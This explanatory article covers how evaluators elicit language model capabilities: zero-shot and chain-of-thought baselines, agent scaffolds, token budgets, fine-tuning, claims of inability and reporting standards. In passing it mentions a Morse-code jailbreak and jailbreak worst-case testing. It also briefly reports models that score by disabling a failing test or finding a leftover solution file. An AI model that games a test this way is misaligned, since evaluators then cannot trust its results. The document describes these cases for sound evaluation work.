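# Eliciting language model capabilities in evaluations: zero-shot and chain-of-thought baselines, agent scaffolds, fine-tuning, and claims that a model cannot do a task

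## What elicitation is and what a score can prove

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and writes text in reply. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. How well the trained model does on a hard task also depends a good deal on how people word the request, whether they let the model reason before it answers, which tools they give it and how long they let it work. Elicitation is everything people do after training to bring out what a model can do on a task.

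Evaluators at AI companies, government institutes and independent testing groups need elicitation because decisions about releasing and safeguarding a model rest partly on its test scores, and a test without elicitation can badly understate what the model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a 2025 guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage planning, give the model a command line or internet access, pick the best of several candidate answers, embed the model in a program that guides it through many steps, or have several copies of it criticise one another's work. The guide cites research that estimates that the gains equal those from five to twenty times more training compute.

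### One task, five tests

In one computer security task, a model receives the source code of a small program and must write an input that overflows a buffer, meaning that the program writes past the end of the memory reserved for the buffer. An evaluator could test the same model on this task in five ways.

1. **A plain question.** The prompt contains the code and an instruction, and the model answers at once. This is a zero-shot test. In the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the term means that the model gets an instruction in ordinary language and no solved examples. It leaves open whether the model may reason or use tools, so a report has to state those separately.
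2. **With reasoning.** The model writes intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before the answer. Older models did this when the prompt asked for it. A reasoning model does it by default, because its developer trained it to, and often has a setting for how much.
3. **As an agent with tools.** A program called an agent scaffold, or harness, calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a compiler and a debugger, returns the results and manages its memory. Now the model can try an input, see that the program did not crash, and try another.
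4. **With a larger budget.** The scaffold stays as it was, but the token budget grows. Tokens are the short chunks of text that models process, and the budget is the total number that the model may read and write in one attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt in their main experiment, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. An evaluator can also allow more attempts, or tell the model whether an answer was right.
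5. **After fine-tuning.** The evaluator trains the model further on solved examples of this task or similar ones, which changes its weights. In 2020 this typically took thousands of examples or more.

Evaluators can also use few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. They can combine it with any of the first four tests.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, says that what an evaluator has tested after fine-tuning depends on what counts as the model. If "the model" means only the weights, a prompt or a tool's output is just more input to the same model, while fine-tuning makes a different one. If it means the whole deployed system, a new scaffold or prompt template also makes a different system. A score after fine-tuning therefore describes what someone can make from the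 original model, which is what an evaluator needs to know if the weights might be stolen.

### Capability as a maximum

Write $S(m, e)$ for the score of model $m$ under elicitation $e$, where $e$ stands for the full recipe: prompt, tools, scaffold, budget and any extra training. Let $E$ be the set of recipes that count for the question at hand. The model's capability under $E$ is then the best score that any of them produces:

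$$C_E(m) = \max_{e \in E} S(m, e)$$

Therefore, $S(m, e) \le C_E(m)$ for every $e$ in $E$. Any valid measurement is a lower bound on capability, and a better recipe can only raise the bound.

Taking the highest score across elicitation methods is safer than relying on the most elaborate method, because more effort does not always help. McFadyen and colleagues note that earlier studies found cases where longer attempts made performance worse.

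The elicitation gap of a test is how far its score falls below the model's capability, $C_E(m) - S(m, e)$. Suppose the model solves 10% of a set of buffer tasks when asked plainly, 40% as an agent and 55% after fine-tuning. Then the plain test has a gap of at least 45 points. The gap could be larger, since a recipe that nobody tried might have scored 70%. If the question is about customers who cannot fine-tune, fine-tuning drops out of $E$ and the known gap shrinks to 30 points.

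The maximum therefore depends heavily on the choice of $E$. If $E$ included training the model on the answers to the test, the maximum would be close to 100% for almost any model and so would be uninformative. If $E$ included only one-line questions, the maximum would show only what a careless user could get from the model. A sensible $E$ depends on who might use the model and what they could do with it. AISI treats elicitation partly as a way of modelling these people, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. In its work on token budgets, AISI now describes capability as a curve over the computation a model may use during the test, instead of a single score.

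The inequality above applies to the true score under $e$, but a measured score also depends on luck. Suppose an evaluator tests each of ten prompts on a different set of 20 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The best of the ten will score about 67% on average, only because it was the luckiest. The evaluator can avoid this error by improving the elicitation on one group of tasks, the development set, and taking the final score on separate tasks, the test set, where the winning prompt would average 50%.

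### Why "can" is easier to show than "cannot"

A model can do a task if some recipe in $E$ makes it succeed, so one sound success is enough to prove it. The claim that a model cannot do the task means that every recipe in $E$ fails, and $E$ contains more prompts, tools and training runs than anyone could try. A failure under $e$ therefore shows only that the model did not do the task under $e$.

Even if the model fails the buffer task in five independent runs, its true success rate under exactly those conditions could still be 45%. A model that succeeds 45% of the time will fail five times in a row about once in twenty.

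Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that completing a task "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities", but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that passing a single test does not establish a capacity. The dispute is mostly about how broad the claim is. A working exploit proves that the system can break that particular program, but not that it can find such flaws in general. Barnett and Thiergart concede this, noting that a score of 60% on a standard set of security questions predicts the score on more questions from that set but is much weaker evidence about real attacks.

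This argument rests on cognitive scientists' distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a subject does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the two ways they can differ with a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists worry about both cases, but according to the paper, researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about models that perform well without the underlying ability.

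Like the anxious student, a model can fail a test of something it is able to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, taking a test of whether it can track another person's mistaken belief. The model may be unable to answer in the required format and yet assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, add that a benchmark score cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that misreads what the tester wants, or from one whose safety training suppresses the ability. A model may also fail because it ran out of tokens under a tight limit.

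Anwar and colleagues conclude that prompting and fine-tuning can reveal an ability but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one. Mahran reports the common view that a claim of inability is only as good as the effort made to elicit the ability.

### Arguing for a ceiling that nobody observes

Nobody observes $C_E(m)$ directly. An evaluator observes the best score among the recipes tried and estimates the ceiling from it. To justify the estimate, the evaluator has to explain how thorough the search was and include a margin for what better methods might add. For example, if the best score after a thorough search is 40% and the evaluator allows 15 points for future improvements, the estimated ceiling is 55%. The 15-point margin is a judgement that others can dispute.

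Efforts to elicit a model's capabilities can miss some of them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that people discovered only after one system's release that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. It concludes more generally that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study of elicitation techniques, also notes that people have drawn previously latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

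When scores level off, the plateau shows only that further increases in the variable the evaluator changed make little difference. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget far beyond the usual figure on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and scores barely moved, but letting the models submit more than one answer did raise them. An evaluator who had varied only the token budget would have mistaken the plateau for the best the models could do.

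The margin has to cover methods that do not exist yet. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that when anyone can download a model's weights, a developer's own testers probably cannot stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose scaffolds and training methods keep improving. The post proposes that developers forecast those improvements and periodically re-run their evaluations as conditions change.

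Companies' reports sometimes cause confusion by using "upper bound" in a narrower sense. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says that OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but later calls the results a lower bound, because different prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs might elicit more. The results can be an upper bound with respect to reasoning effort and still be a lower bound overall, because $E$ includes many other settings.

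OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains another limited upper bound. Astra scored 63.33% on a multiple-choice test of hands-on biological knowledge, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. But it declined to answer many of the questions fully, and counting all those replies as correct raises the score to 90.00%, above the baseline. This adjustment puts an upper bound on how much refusals could have lowered the score. It doesn't account for questions that Astra answered incorrectly but might get right with better tools or further training.

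### What the floor and the ceiling are for

Worst-case elicitation means testing a model under the plainest conditions, usually zero-shot, to find the floor of its performance. This floor is only approximate, since the model would score even lower with a garbled prompt. Best-case elicitation means testing the model under the conditions the evaluator expects to give the highest score.

The floor roughly measures what an ordinary user gets by typing a request and taking the first reply. OpenAI runs the GPT-5.6 models at their lowest reasoning settings for its safety tests, but not its capability tests, because it says this captures the vast majority of use. The floor is also the baseline testers need to work out how much a scaffold added, or whether a new model beats an old one because of its training or because they gave it better tools.

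The best elicited score indicates what a skilled or hostile user may get from a model. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that results at high token budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets show how accessible an ability is, including to people with little money who would misuse it.

"Worst case" has a second meaning in discussions of risk, where it refers to a determined adversary who gets everything out of the model that it has. OpenAI uses the phrase in this sense when it reports Astra's "worst-case defender success rate" against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. An attacker gets $n$ attempts, and Astra passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all $n$. More effort by the attacker makes this a harder test for the model's safeguards. Measuring worst-case risk therefore requires eliciting the model's best performance,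 and an evaluator who reports the floor as the worst case has measured nearly the opposite of what a safety team wants to know.

### Two ways to be wrong

Weak elicitation causes evaluations to underestimate what a model can do. In the standard example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark's original test. Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Treating the original score as the model's limit would have underestimated its success rate over several attempts by a factor of twenty.

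Overestimation has more varied causes, one of which is memorised answers. OpenAI published an estimate by AISI of how long a mathematics problem Astra can solve without writing out any reasoning: 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that contamination might have inflated the estimate. If the problems and solutions were in the training data, Astra could have recalled some answers instead of working them out.

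Lucky guesses are easier to guard against. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five independent attempts. This rule works for tasks like the buffer exploit, where a blind guess almost never succeeds. It would do little to rule out lucky guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions, where random guessing meets the threshold 37% of the time. The researchers removed such questions from one of their benchmarks.

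The least clear cause is a skill that the test itself teaches. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add but not multiply. An evaluator explains the multiplication algorithm in the prompt, step by step and with worked examples, and the model then multiplies correctly. They regard the general problem of telling whether a prompt revealed an ability or created one as open.

When assessing misuse, it may be enough to ask who could have written the prompt. If any user could have, the score is a fair guide to what users can get from the model, whether or not it already had the skill. But the score overstates what an attacker could do if writing the prompt took expert knowledge the attacker lacks.

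## Stating the claim and the test conditions

Before running the test, an evaluator must decide what claim the result will support, whose use of the model the test imitates, and how much effort to put into elicitation. These choices determine $E$, the set of recipes that count.

Official guidance also starts with the purpose of the evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the US standards agency's draft guidance in January 2026, puts defining the objective in the first of three stages. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, explains that the purpose affects every later decision, from choosing tasks to scoring and reporting results.

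### What each claim needs

To claim that a model can do a task, the evaluator needs a genuine success that others can repeat. Models sometimes score without solving the task. The International Network's guide gives examples: a model may look up the answer online, disable a failing test, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of the runs, and cut off internet access unless the task requires it.

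A claim that the model cannot do the task needs much stronger conditions. A model may refuse a task it could do, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from around the end of the institute's first year, asks developers for a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the one they will release, and for the ability to switch safeguards off. It also asks for fine-tuning access and regular discussions with the company's own testers, who know most about getting results from the model. The tasks must also cover the whole claim. AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of computer security, so a model that fails every buffer task may still be good at attacking websites.

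To claim that one model beats another, the evaluator must grade both models' answers the same way. Whether both should also get the same prompt and settings depends on what "beats" means. Suppose that with a prompt written for model A, A solves 40% of the buffer tasks and model B solves 35%. The evaluator then spends a week tuning the elicitation for each model, and A now solves 45% and B solves 55%. A is the better choice for someone who will use the original prompt, but B has the higher best known score. AISI regards it as an open question how much tailored elicitation each model should get when time is short.

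Comparisons also need many tasks. If two models have true success rates of 40% and 35%, and each attempts its own random set of 100 tasks, the weaker model will score higher about one time in five. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take almost 1,500 tasks per model, though fewer if both models attempt the same tasks. To compare a model with people, the evaluator has to decide how expert the people should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and what incentive they have to try hard.

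A claim that a model will soon be able to do a task is a forecast, and a test that records only complete successes gives little basis for one. AISI suggests awarding partial credit or splitting hard tasks into steps. For the buffer task, the steps might be finding the flaw, crashing the program, taking control of what it does next, and running code of the attacker's choice. Two models that both score zero on the full task could differ greatly in how many of these steps they complete. The evaluator also has to test successive models under the same conditions.

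AISI thinks elicitation may help with forecasting, because what a model does today with a lot of help could indicate what later models will do with less. It describes this approach as promising and potentially cheap, but does not present it as an established method.

### Whose use the test imitates

AISI points out that subject knowledge helps malicious users write the prompt and judge whether the reply is any good. Their skill, money and access to the model also matter. Someone who has stolen the weights can train the safeguards away, which a user of a company's chat service cannot do because they cannot change the weights.

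For the buffer tasks, an evaluator might model three possible attackers like this:

| Attacker | Prompts | Tools and budget | Safeguards | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chat subscription | Plain requests | Whatever the service includes | On | No |
| Criminal group with programmers | Written by security specialists | Public scaffold, thousands of dollars | On, but jailbreaks allowed | Only if the developer offers it |
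| State with stolen weights | Specialists plus automated search | Custom scaffold, very large budget | Removed | Yes |

A specialist will probably be bad at imitating a novice's prompts. AISI suggests that evaluators take prompts directly from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. It plans more specialised elicitation for motivated attackers with ample resources.

What attackers can do also changes over time, so a conclusion about what novices can do with a model needs to include a date. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, a novice can download in minutes what took specialists months to build. AISI lists new agent frameworks, new ways around safeguards and new tools as reasons to retest a released model.

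Some evaluations concern ordinary use rather than attackers. A company choosing a model to answer customers' questions wants to know how well the model will answer them, and a score from an elaborate scaffold that the company will never run is of little use. The International Network therefore defines elicitation as bringing out capabilities to the level relevant to the question, which is not always the maximum.

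### How much effort to spend

In its early work, AISI sorted tests into three tiers. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Standard testing takes one to two weeks and adds elicitation tailored to the model, a close look at particular successes and failures, and some probing by experts. Elevated testing can take several weeks and involves full teams of experts, sometimes with studies that measure how much the model helps people. A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to testing at the next.

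This arrangement saves effort, but a model whose ability appears only under careful elicitation might never trigger that elicitation. AISI says light tests give low confidence that they have reached the model's most advanced capabilities and may produce false negatives. It calls how far they can stand in for the heavier tests an open question. An evaluator who hopes to claim that a model cannot do a task should base the elicitation effort on the attacker in question, and keep to it even if the first scores are low.

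Writing the plan down in advance makes it harder to adjust the claim to fit the score. AISI drafts, reviews and approves its experiments before it starts work on the model. The plan covers the tasks, baselines, scoring rules and the kind of headline statement to expect. It sets guidelines for finding prompts and tool settings but doesn't specify the final ones, since nobody knows which will work until they have tried the model.

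### AISI's elicitation protocol

AISI's 2025 elicitation protocol is a checklist for the experiment itself. AISI wrote it because elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks, so teams had trouble building on each other's results. The International Network's guide cites the protocol and adds specific numbers to parts of it. The guide mainly covers question-and-answer tests and leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, though many of its practices also apply to agents.

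The tester begins with a baseline, a simple setup against which to measure any gains. The other setups depend on the question. To find out whether a debugger helps, the tester compares two setups that differ only in the debugger. Finding out how high the score can go requires a search through many setups. The tester also has to decide how to combine the results of repeated attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its average score is 10%, but in ten independent attempts it will solve about 65% of the tasks at least once.

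A pilot study then catches problems before the expensive runs. The International Network advises evaluators to start with small runs and compare the results with the developer's published scores, because the company hosting a model may degrade it, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision. A tiny pilot will catch only severe faults. If a model that should solve 80% of tasks fails all of the first five, something is almost certainly broken, but a drop from 80% to 60% could easily go unnoticed in five tasks.

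The most important safeguard against overestimation is to keep the development set and the test set apart. The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, which the tester reads closely to see how the model behaves.
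- A tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set of 20–30%, which the tester does not look at until the tuning is finished.

With 100 buffer tasks, this could mean 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. A score of 50% on only 24 tasks would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The guide says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more. Someone with 2,000 tasks could tune on 200 and keep most of the rest for the final test.

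Even with separate sets, answers can leak from one to the other. If each set has a task that uses a slightly different version of the same program, a prompt with hints about one task will also help with the other. The tester can prevent this by putting all versions of a program in the same set. But if the sets become too different, a recipe tuned on one may work badly on the other, and the final score will then understate what the model can do. In its protocol, AISI asks testers to deal with both leakage and a shift in the kind of task.

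AISI's researchers record negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments. These records can also support a claim that a model cannot do a task, since a list of twelve failed scaffolds is better evidence than a single low score. The International Network asks evaluators to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results, including settings they later dropped.

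The rest of the protocol covers the craft of writing effective prompts, building scaffolds, choosing suitable tools, and finding and fixing egregious failures. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, so two competent teams could follow the protocol and still get different scores.

### When papers leave the conditions out

Most published research on language models does not come from institutes with a protocol. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how well academic papers describe what they tested. For the September 2026 version, they began with 112,303 records from OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. They kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on an applied task, such as medical diagnosis or programming, and gave a numerical result. A language model extracted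 the details from the titles and abstracts, and also had the full text of 4,766 papers. Two people coded a sample by hand as a check.

To compare models, the audit uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best public model at the time of the test. The median difference was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it, or about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

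The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests were run, which only 18.4% of the full texts state. For the other papers, the audit generally assumes a date 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. Among the 746 papers that state a date and whose model has a score, the median is 3.52, and at least a quarter tested the best model available.

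The lower figure does not rely on guessed dates, but it may not represent the whole literature. Medical papers state a date far more often than programming papers, and authors who report dates may also choose models more carefully. The data cannot show how much of the difference comes from wrong guesses and how much from the different mix of papers.

Missing version names cause a similar problem. In many papers, the model is named only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 189 cases the full text named the actual model, and the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. Excluding every paper with an unspecified ChatGPT lowers the median gap to 7.49 points, while assuming that each of those papers used the best model then available in ChatGPT lowers it to 2.21. The models tested in the typical paper seem to lag behind the best models, but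 the disclosed details are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 15 points.

Readers of the abstracts often cannot tell that a result concerns an older model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. The odds of an abstract doing this rose by about 23% per publication year.

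The papers report even less about elicitation. Of the full texts on models that can reason, 21.2% report whether reasoning was on, compared with only 2.2% of the corresponding abstracts. Full texts describe the prompting strategy in 71.9% of cases where it applies, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools report whether the model had access to any tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclose every applicable setting. Someone who reads that a model failed at a task usually cannot judge how hard the researchers tried to make it succeed.

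Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation. They note that a study of a weaker model can still reach a correct conclusion. The best model may fail at some of the tasks too. A study that doesn't mention reasoning may also have had it turned on.

The audit did not find that researchers who report failures tend to test older models. Papers with negative conclusions tested models that were 0.29 points closer to the best model than those in papers with positive conclusions, a difference that could easily be chance.

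The main figure also compares two different models on an index that takes each model's best result across settings, so it doesn't measure an elicitation gap. A paper that tested the best model of its day with reasoning switched off would have a gap of zero by this measure. The audit's point estimate may therefore exaggerate how old the tested models were and miss much of the effect of weak elicitation.

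The audit includes an example of how modest losses from such weaknesses could compound. It starts with a score of 80.8% on a programming benchmark and removes reasoning, tools, a scaffold and other help in nine steps, ending at 9.9%. This final figure is not a measured result. Six of the nine reductions are estimates, and the three measured ones also involve a switch to an older model. Multiplying the reductions assumes that the steps are independent, although better performance on one can make up for a weakness in another.

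### Reporting one score

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Three items identify the test: the exact model version, the provider and access method, and the dates. Three cover the comparison: which of a developer's larger or smaller models the evaluators tested and why, whether they mean to describe the best AI available or something more limited, and what they compared the model with. Five cover elicitation: whether reasoning was on, how much reasoning the model could do, its tools, its scaffold, and the prompting strategy. The last two cover the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

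The paper proposes that journals reject submissions that omit the exact version, the scope of the claim or, where it applies, the reasoning status. Reporting these would take about two sentences. The checklist's companion specification instead bases rejection on the version and the date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two. The audit had trouble with missing dates, which is a good reason to require them.

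No item is devoted to the total token budget, the safeguards or the separation of development and test sets, all of which matter for elicitation. A report on an imaginary model, M-Large, could include them like this:

> M-Large exploited 101 of 240 buffer-overflow programs on the first attempt (42%; 95% interval 36–48%) and 158 (66%) within five independent attempts. We tested version m-large-2026-10-14 through the developer's API, with safeguards on, on 2–6 November 2026, when it was the developer's strongest public model. We used the highest reasoning setting and default sampling, and gave the model a compiler and a debugger but no internet access. Our single-agent scaffold, version 1.3, allowed 5 million tokens per attempt and gave no feedback between attempts. The prompt contained no solved examples; we chose it from twelve candidates using 60 other programs. M-Large refused at least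 once on 9 of the 82 programs that it did not exploit within five attempts. With the same prompt and reasoning setting but no tools or scaffold, it exploited 24 of the 240 programs (10%) on the first attempt. These results apply only to M-Large under these conditions.

The short version, "AI exploits 66% of vulnerable programs", would omit that this took up to five attempts. A reader who saw only the 10% figure might conclude that the model was nearly harmless. The full entry also gives another team enough detail to try for a higher score, perhaps by turning off the safeguards and starting with the 9 programs on which M-Large refused.

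## Running zero-shot and chain-of-thought baselines

M-Large's 10% score without tools came from one prompt with no solved examples, at the highest reasoning setting. An evaluator can't tell from that score alone whether the reasoning mattered, or whether a few examples would have doubled the score. To find out, the evaluator runs the same programs under four conditions, which differ only in whether the prompt contains solved examples and whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

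| | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | Direct answer: "Reply with the input and nothing else" | Zero-shot with reasoning: "Work through the code step by step, then give the input" |
| A few solved examples | Few-shot: each example shows a program and an input that breaks it | Few-shot with reasoning: each example also shows how to find the input |

### What each comparison isolates

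Subtracting the direct-answer score from the zero-shot score with reasoning gives the effect of reasoning when the model has only an instruction. Subtracting the direct-answer score from the few-shot score gives the effect of the examples, which is harder to interpret because examples show the answer format, clarify ambiguous questions, and may reveal something about the method.

The measured effect of reasoning can change when both prompts include examples. Suppose a model scores 20% zero-shot with direct answers and 45% zero-shot with reasoning, then 35% few-shot with direct answers and 50% few-shot with reasoning. Reasoning adds 25 points without examples but only 15 with them. The other 10 points probably came from something the examples also supply, such as a clearer idea of the format.

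The opposite can happen too. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, compared direct answers with reasoning on 20 datasets, with and without examples in the prompt. Adding examples mostly left the pattern of gains from reasoning unchanged, but on one dataset about assigning people to teams, reasoning began to help only when the prompt included them. The researchers attribute this to the last step to the answer, which is complicated to describe and easier to follow in an example.

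### Why writing things down helps

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below. A model with $L$ layers that must answer at once therefore has room for about $L$ dependent steps before it commits to the first token of its answer. But every token it writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, where all later computation can use it. If the model writes $T$ tokens before answering, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows to about

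$$L \times (T + 1)$$

For a model with 80 layers, that is 80 steps for an immediate answer and about 16,000 after 200 tokens of reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. The written solution lists 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers, then adds 9 + 180 + 1,203 to get 1,392. After writing down the three counts, a model only has to multiply and add, but a model that answers directly has to do all of this work before it writes anything.

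Wei and colleagues tested rival explanations for why chain-of-thought prompting helps, using two of Google's models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. If reasoning merely prompted the model to recall relevant knowledge, it should also help when it comes after the answer, but models that answered first and reasoned afterwards did no better than models that didn't reason at all. Asking for only an equation before the answer helped little, as did asking for a row of dots, which was meant to give the model extra computation with no content.

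The experiment with dots is the weakest of these. It used as many dots as there were characters in the equation, which is usually much shorter than a full written solution. The result is also dated. Many recent models improve at mathematics when meaningless filler text precedes a forced immediate answer, while models from before 2024 did not. Filler in the prompt gives the model more places to compute in parallel, though it does not lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

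Sprague and colleagues tested whether chain of thought helps more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. They had models write a plan for each problem as a short program or a set of logical formulas. The model then either answered from the plan at once or worked through it in writing, or an external program executed it. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan. In most cases, the external program did better still. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such programs, which is one reason to expect further gains from an agent scaffold with tools.

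### The results of 2022 and what they left out

Before 2022, researchers mostly gave models example questions with only their answers. Wei and colleagues added written reasoning to eight such examples, and the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from about 18% to 57% on GSM8K. An evaluator who used the ordinary prompt would have underestimated what the same model could score by a factor of three.

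The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than with ordinary examples. On single-step problems, even the largest models gained very little or got worse. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions in which one model reached the right answer and found the reasoning sound in 48. Of 50 with wrong answers, 23 needed only a minor correction, such as fixing an arithmetic slip or adding a missing step.

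Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples were not essential. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. They also found gains on puzzles about letters, coins and dates, but these too are solved in a definite sequence of steps.

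Chain-of-thought reasoning helps mainly with symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks, though many researchers came to assume that it helps with almost any hard question. Sprague and colleagues analyzed 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without.

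They then ran 14 models themselves, without examples in the prompt, and got a similar pattern:

| Type of question | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbols and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Everyday language and loosely structured reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

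Even the gain on knowledge questions came largely from mathematics. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the improvement came from items where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

The overall pattern is convincing, but reasoning sometimes helps outside mathematics and logic too. Sprague and colleagues made 182 comparisons outside those areas, each between a model's scores on a dataset with and without reasoning. Reasoning produced a significant gain in 59 of them, despite a very strict threshold set to allow for the number of tests. Twenty-six of those gains were on MMLU and its harder successor, and the remaining 33 were on other datasets.

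Averages also hide large gains and losses. On the team-assignment dataset, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 63.2% to 80.4% and lowered that of Phi-3 Small, a much smaller model, from 61.6% to 47.2%. An evaluator therefore can't skip either condition based on the type of task.

The results on GPQA are suspect. GPQA consists of difficult science questions with four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and all 14 models scored between 18% and 29%, with or without reasoning. When models of such different strength all perform near chance, a fault in the prompts or the scoring is a likely explanation, and the lack of a gain is not evidence about whether reasoning helps. Sprague and colleagues count GPQA as mathematics, so it probably also lowers the average gain they report for mathematics.

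They caution that reasoning uses more computation than answering directly, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount. Matching computation matters when choosing the cheapest way to run a model, but less when estimating the most it can do, because an attacker who can afford the extra tokens will use them.

### How the measurement distorts the difference

The score in each condition depends on more than the model. In the notation of Sprague and colleagues, the evaluator wraps a question $q$ in instructions $I$, draws a reply $\tilde{y}$ from the model, and then uses a parser to extract the answer $a$:

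$$\tilde{y} \sim p(y \mid I(q)), \qquad a = \text{extract}(\tilde{y})$$

The form of $\tilde{y}$ differs between conditions, so a parser that works well in one may misread replies in another. For example, a parser that takes the first number in the reply will pick up an intermediate result if the answer follows a page of reasoning. A parser that expects a bare answer will reject a correct direct reply that begins with "Sure, here is the input". Sprague and colleagues adapted their parser to each model and dataset until few replies were unreadable. Evaluators should report the share of unreadable replies in each condition, since a difference in that share can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

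The model may also ignore the instruction. ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out reasoning by default in 2024 when given a suitable problem, so leaving out "think step by step" did not produce a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues told the models to answer immediately and checked how early in the reply the answer appeared.

If some replies in the direct-answer condition contain reasoning anyway, dropping those items would leave an easier set, because the model probably reasons most often on the hard ones. A strict length limit enforces the condition, but a model that starts to explain itself may be cut off before it answers and score zero on that item. Running the evaluation with and without the limit shows how much the limit changes the score.

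Refusals need a separate count for the same reason. A model that has space to reason may notice that an exploit could be harmful and decline, while solved examples may make the request look routine. Either would change the score without any change in ability. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer in Astra's biology test, and evaluators can adapt this method to compare two conditions. They count refusals as correct in one condition and wrong in the other, then swap the two. This gives the largest and smallest differences that could have appeared without refusals.

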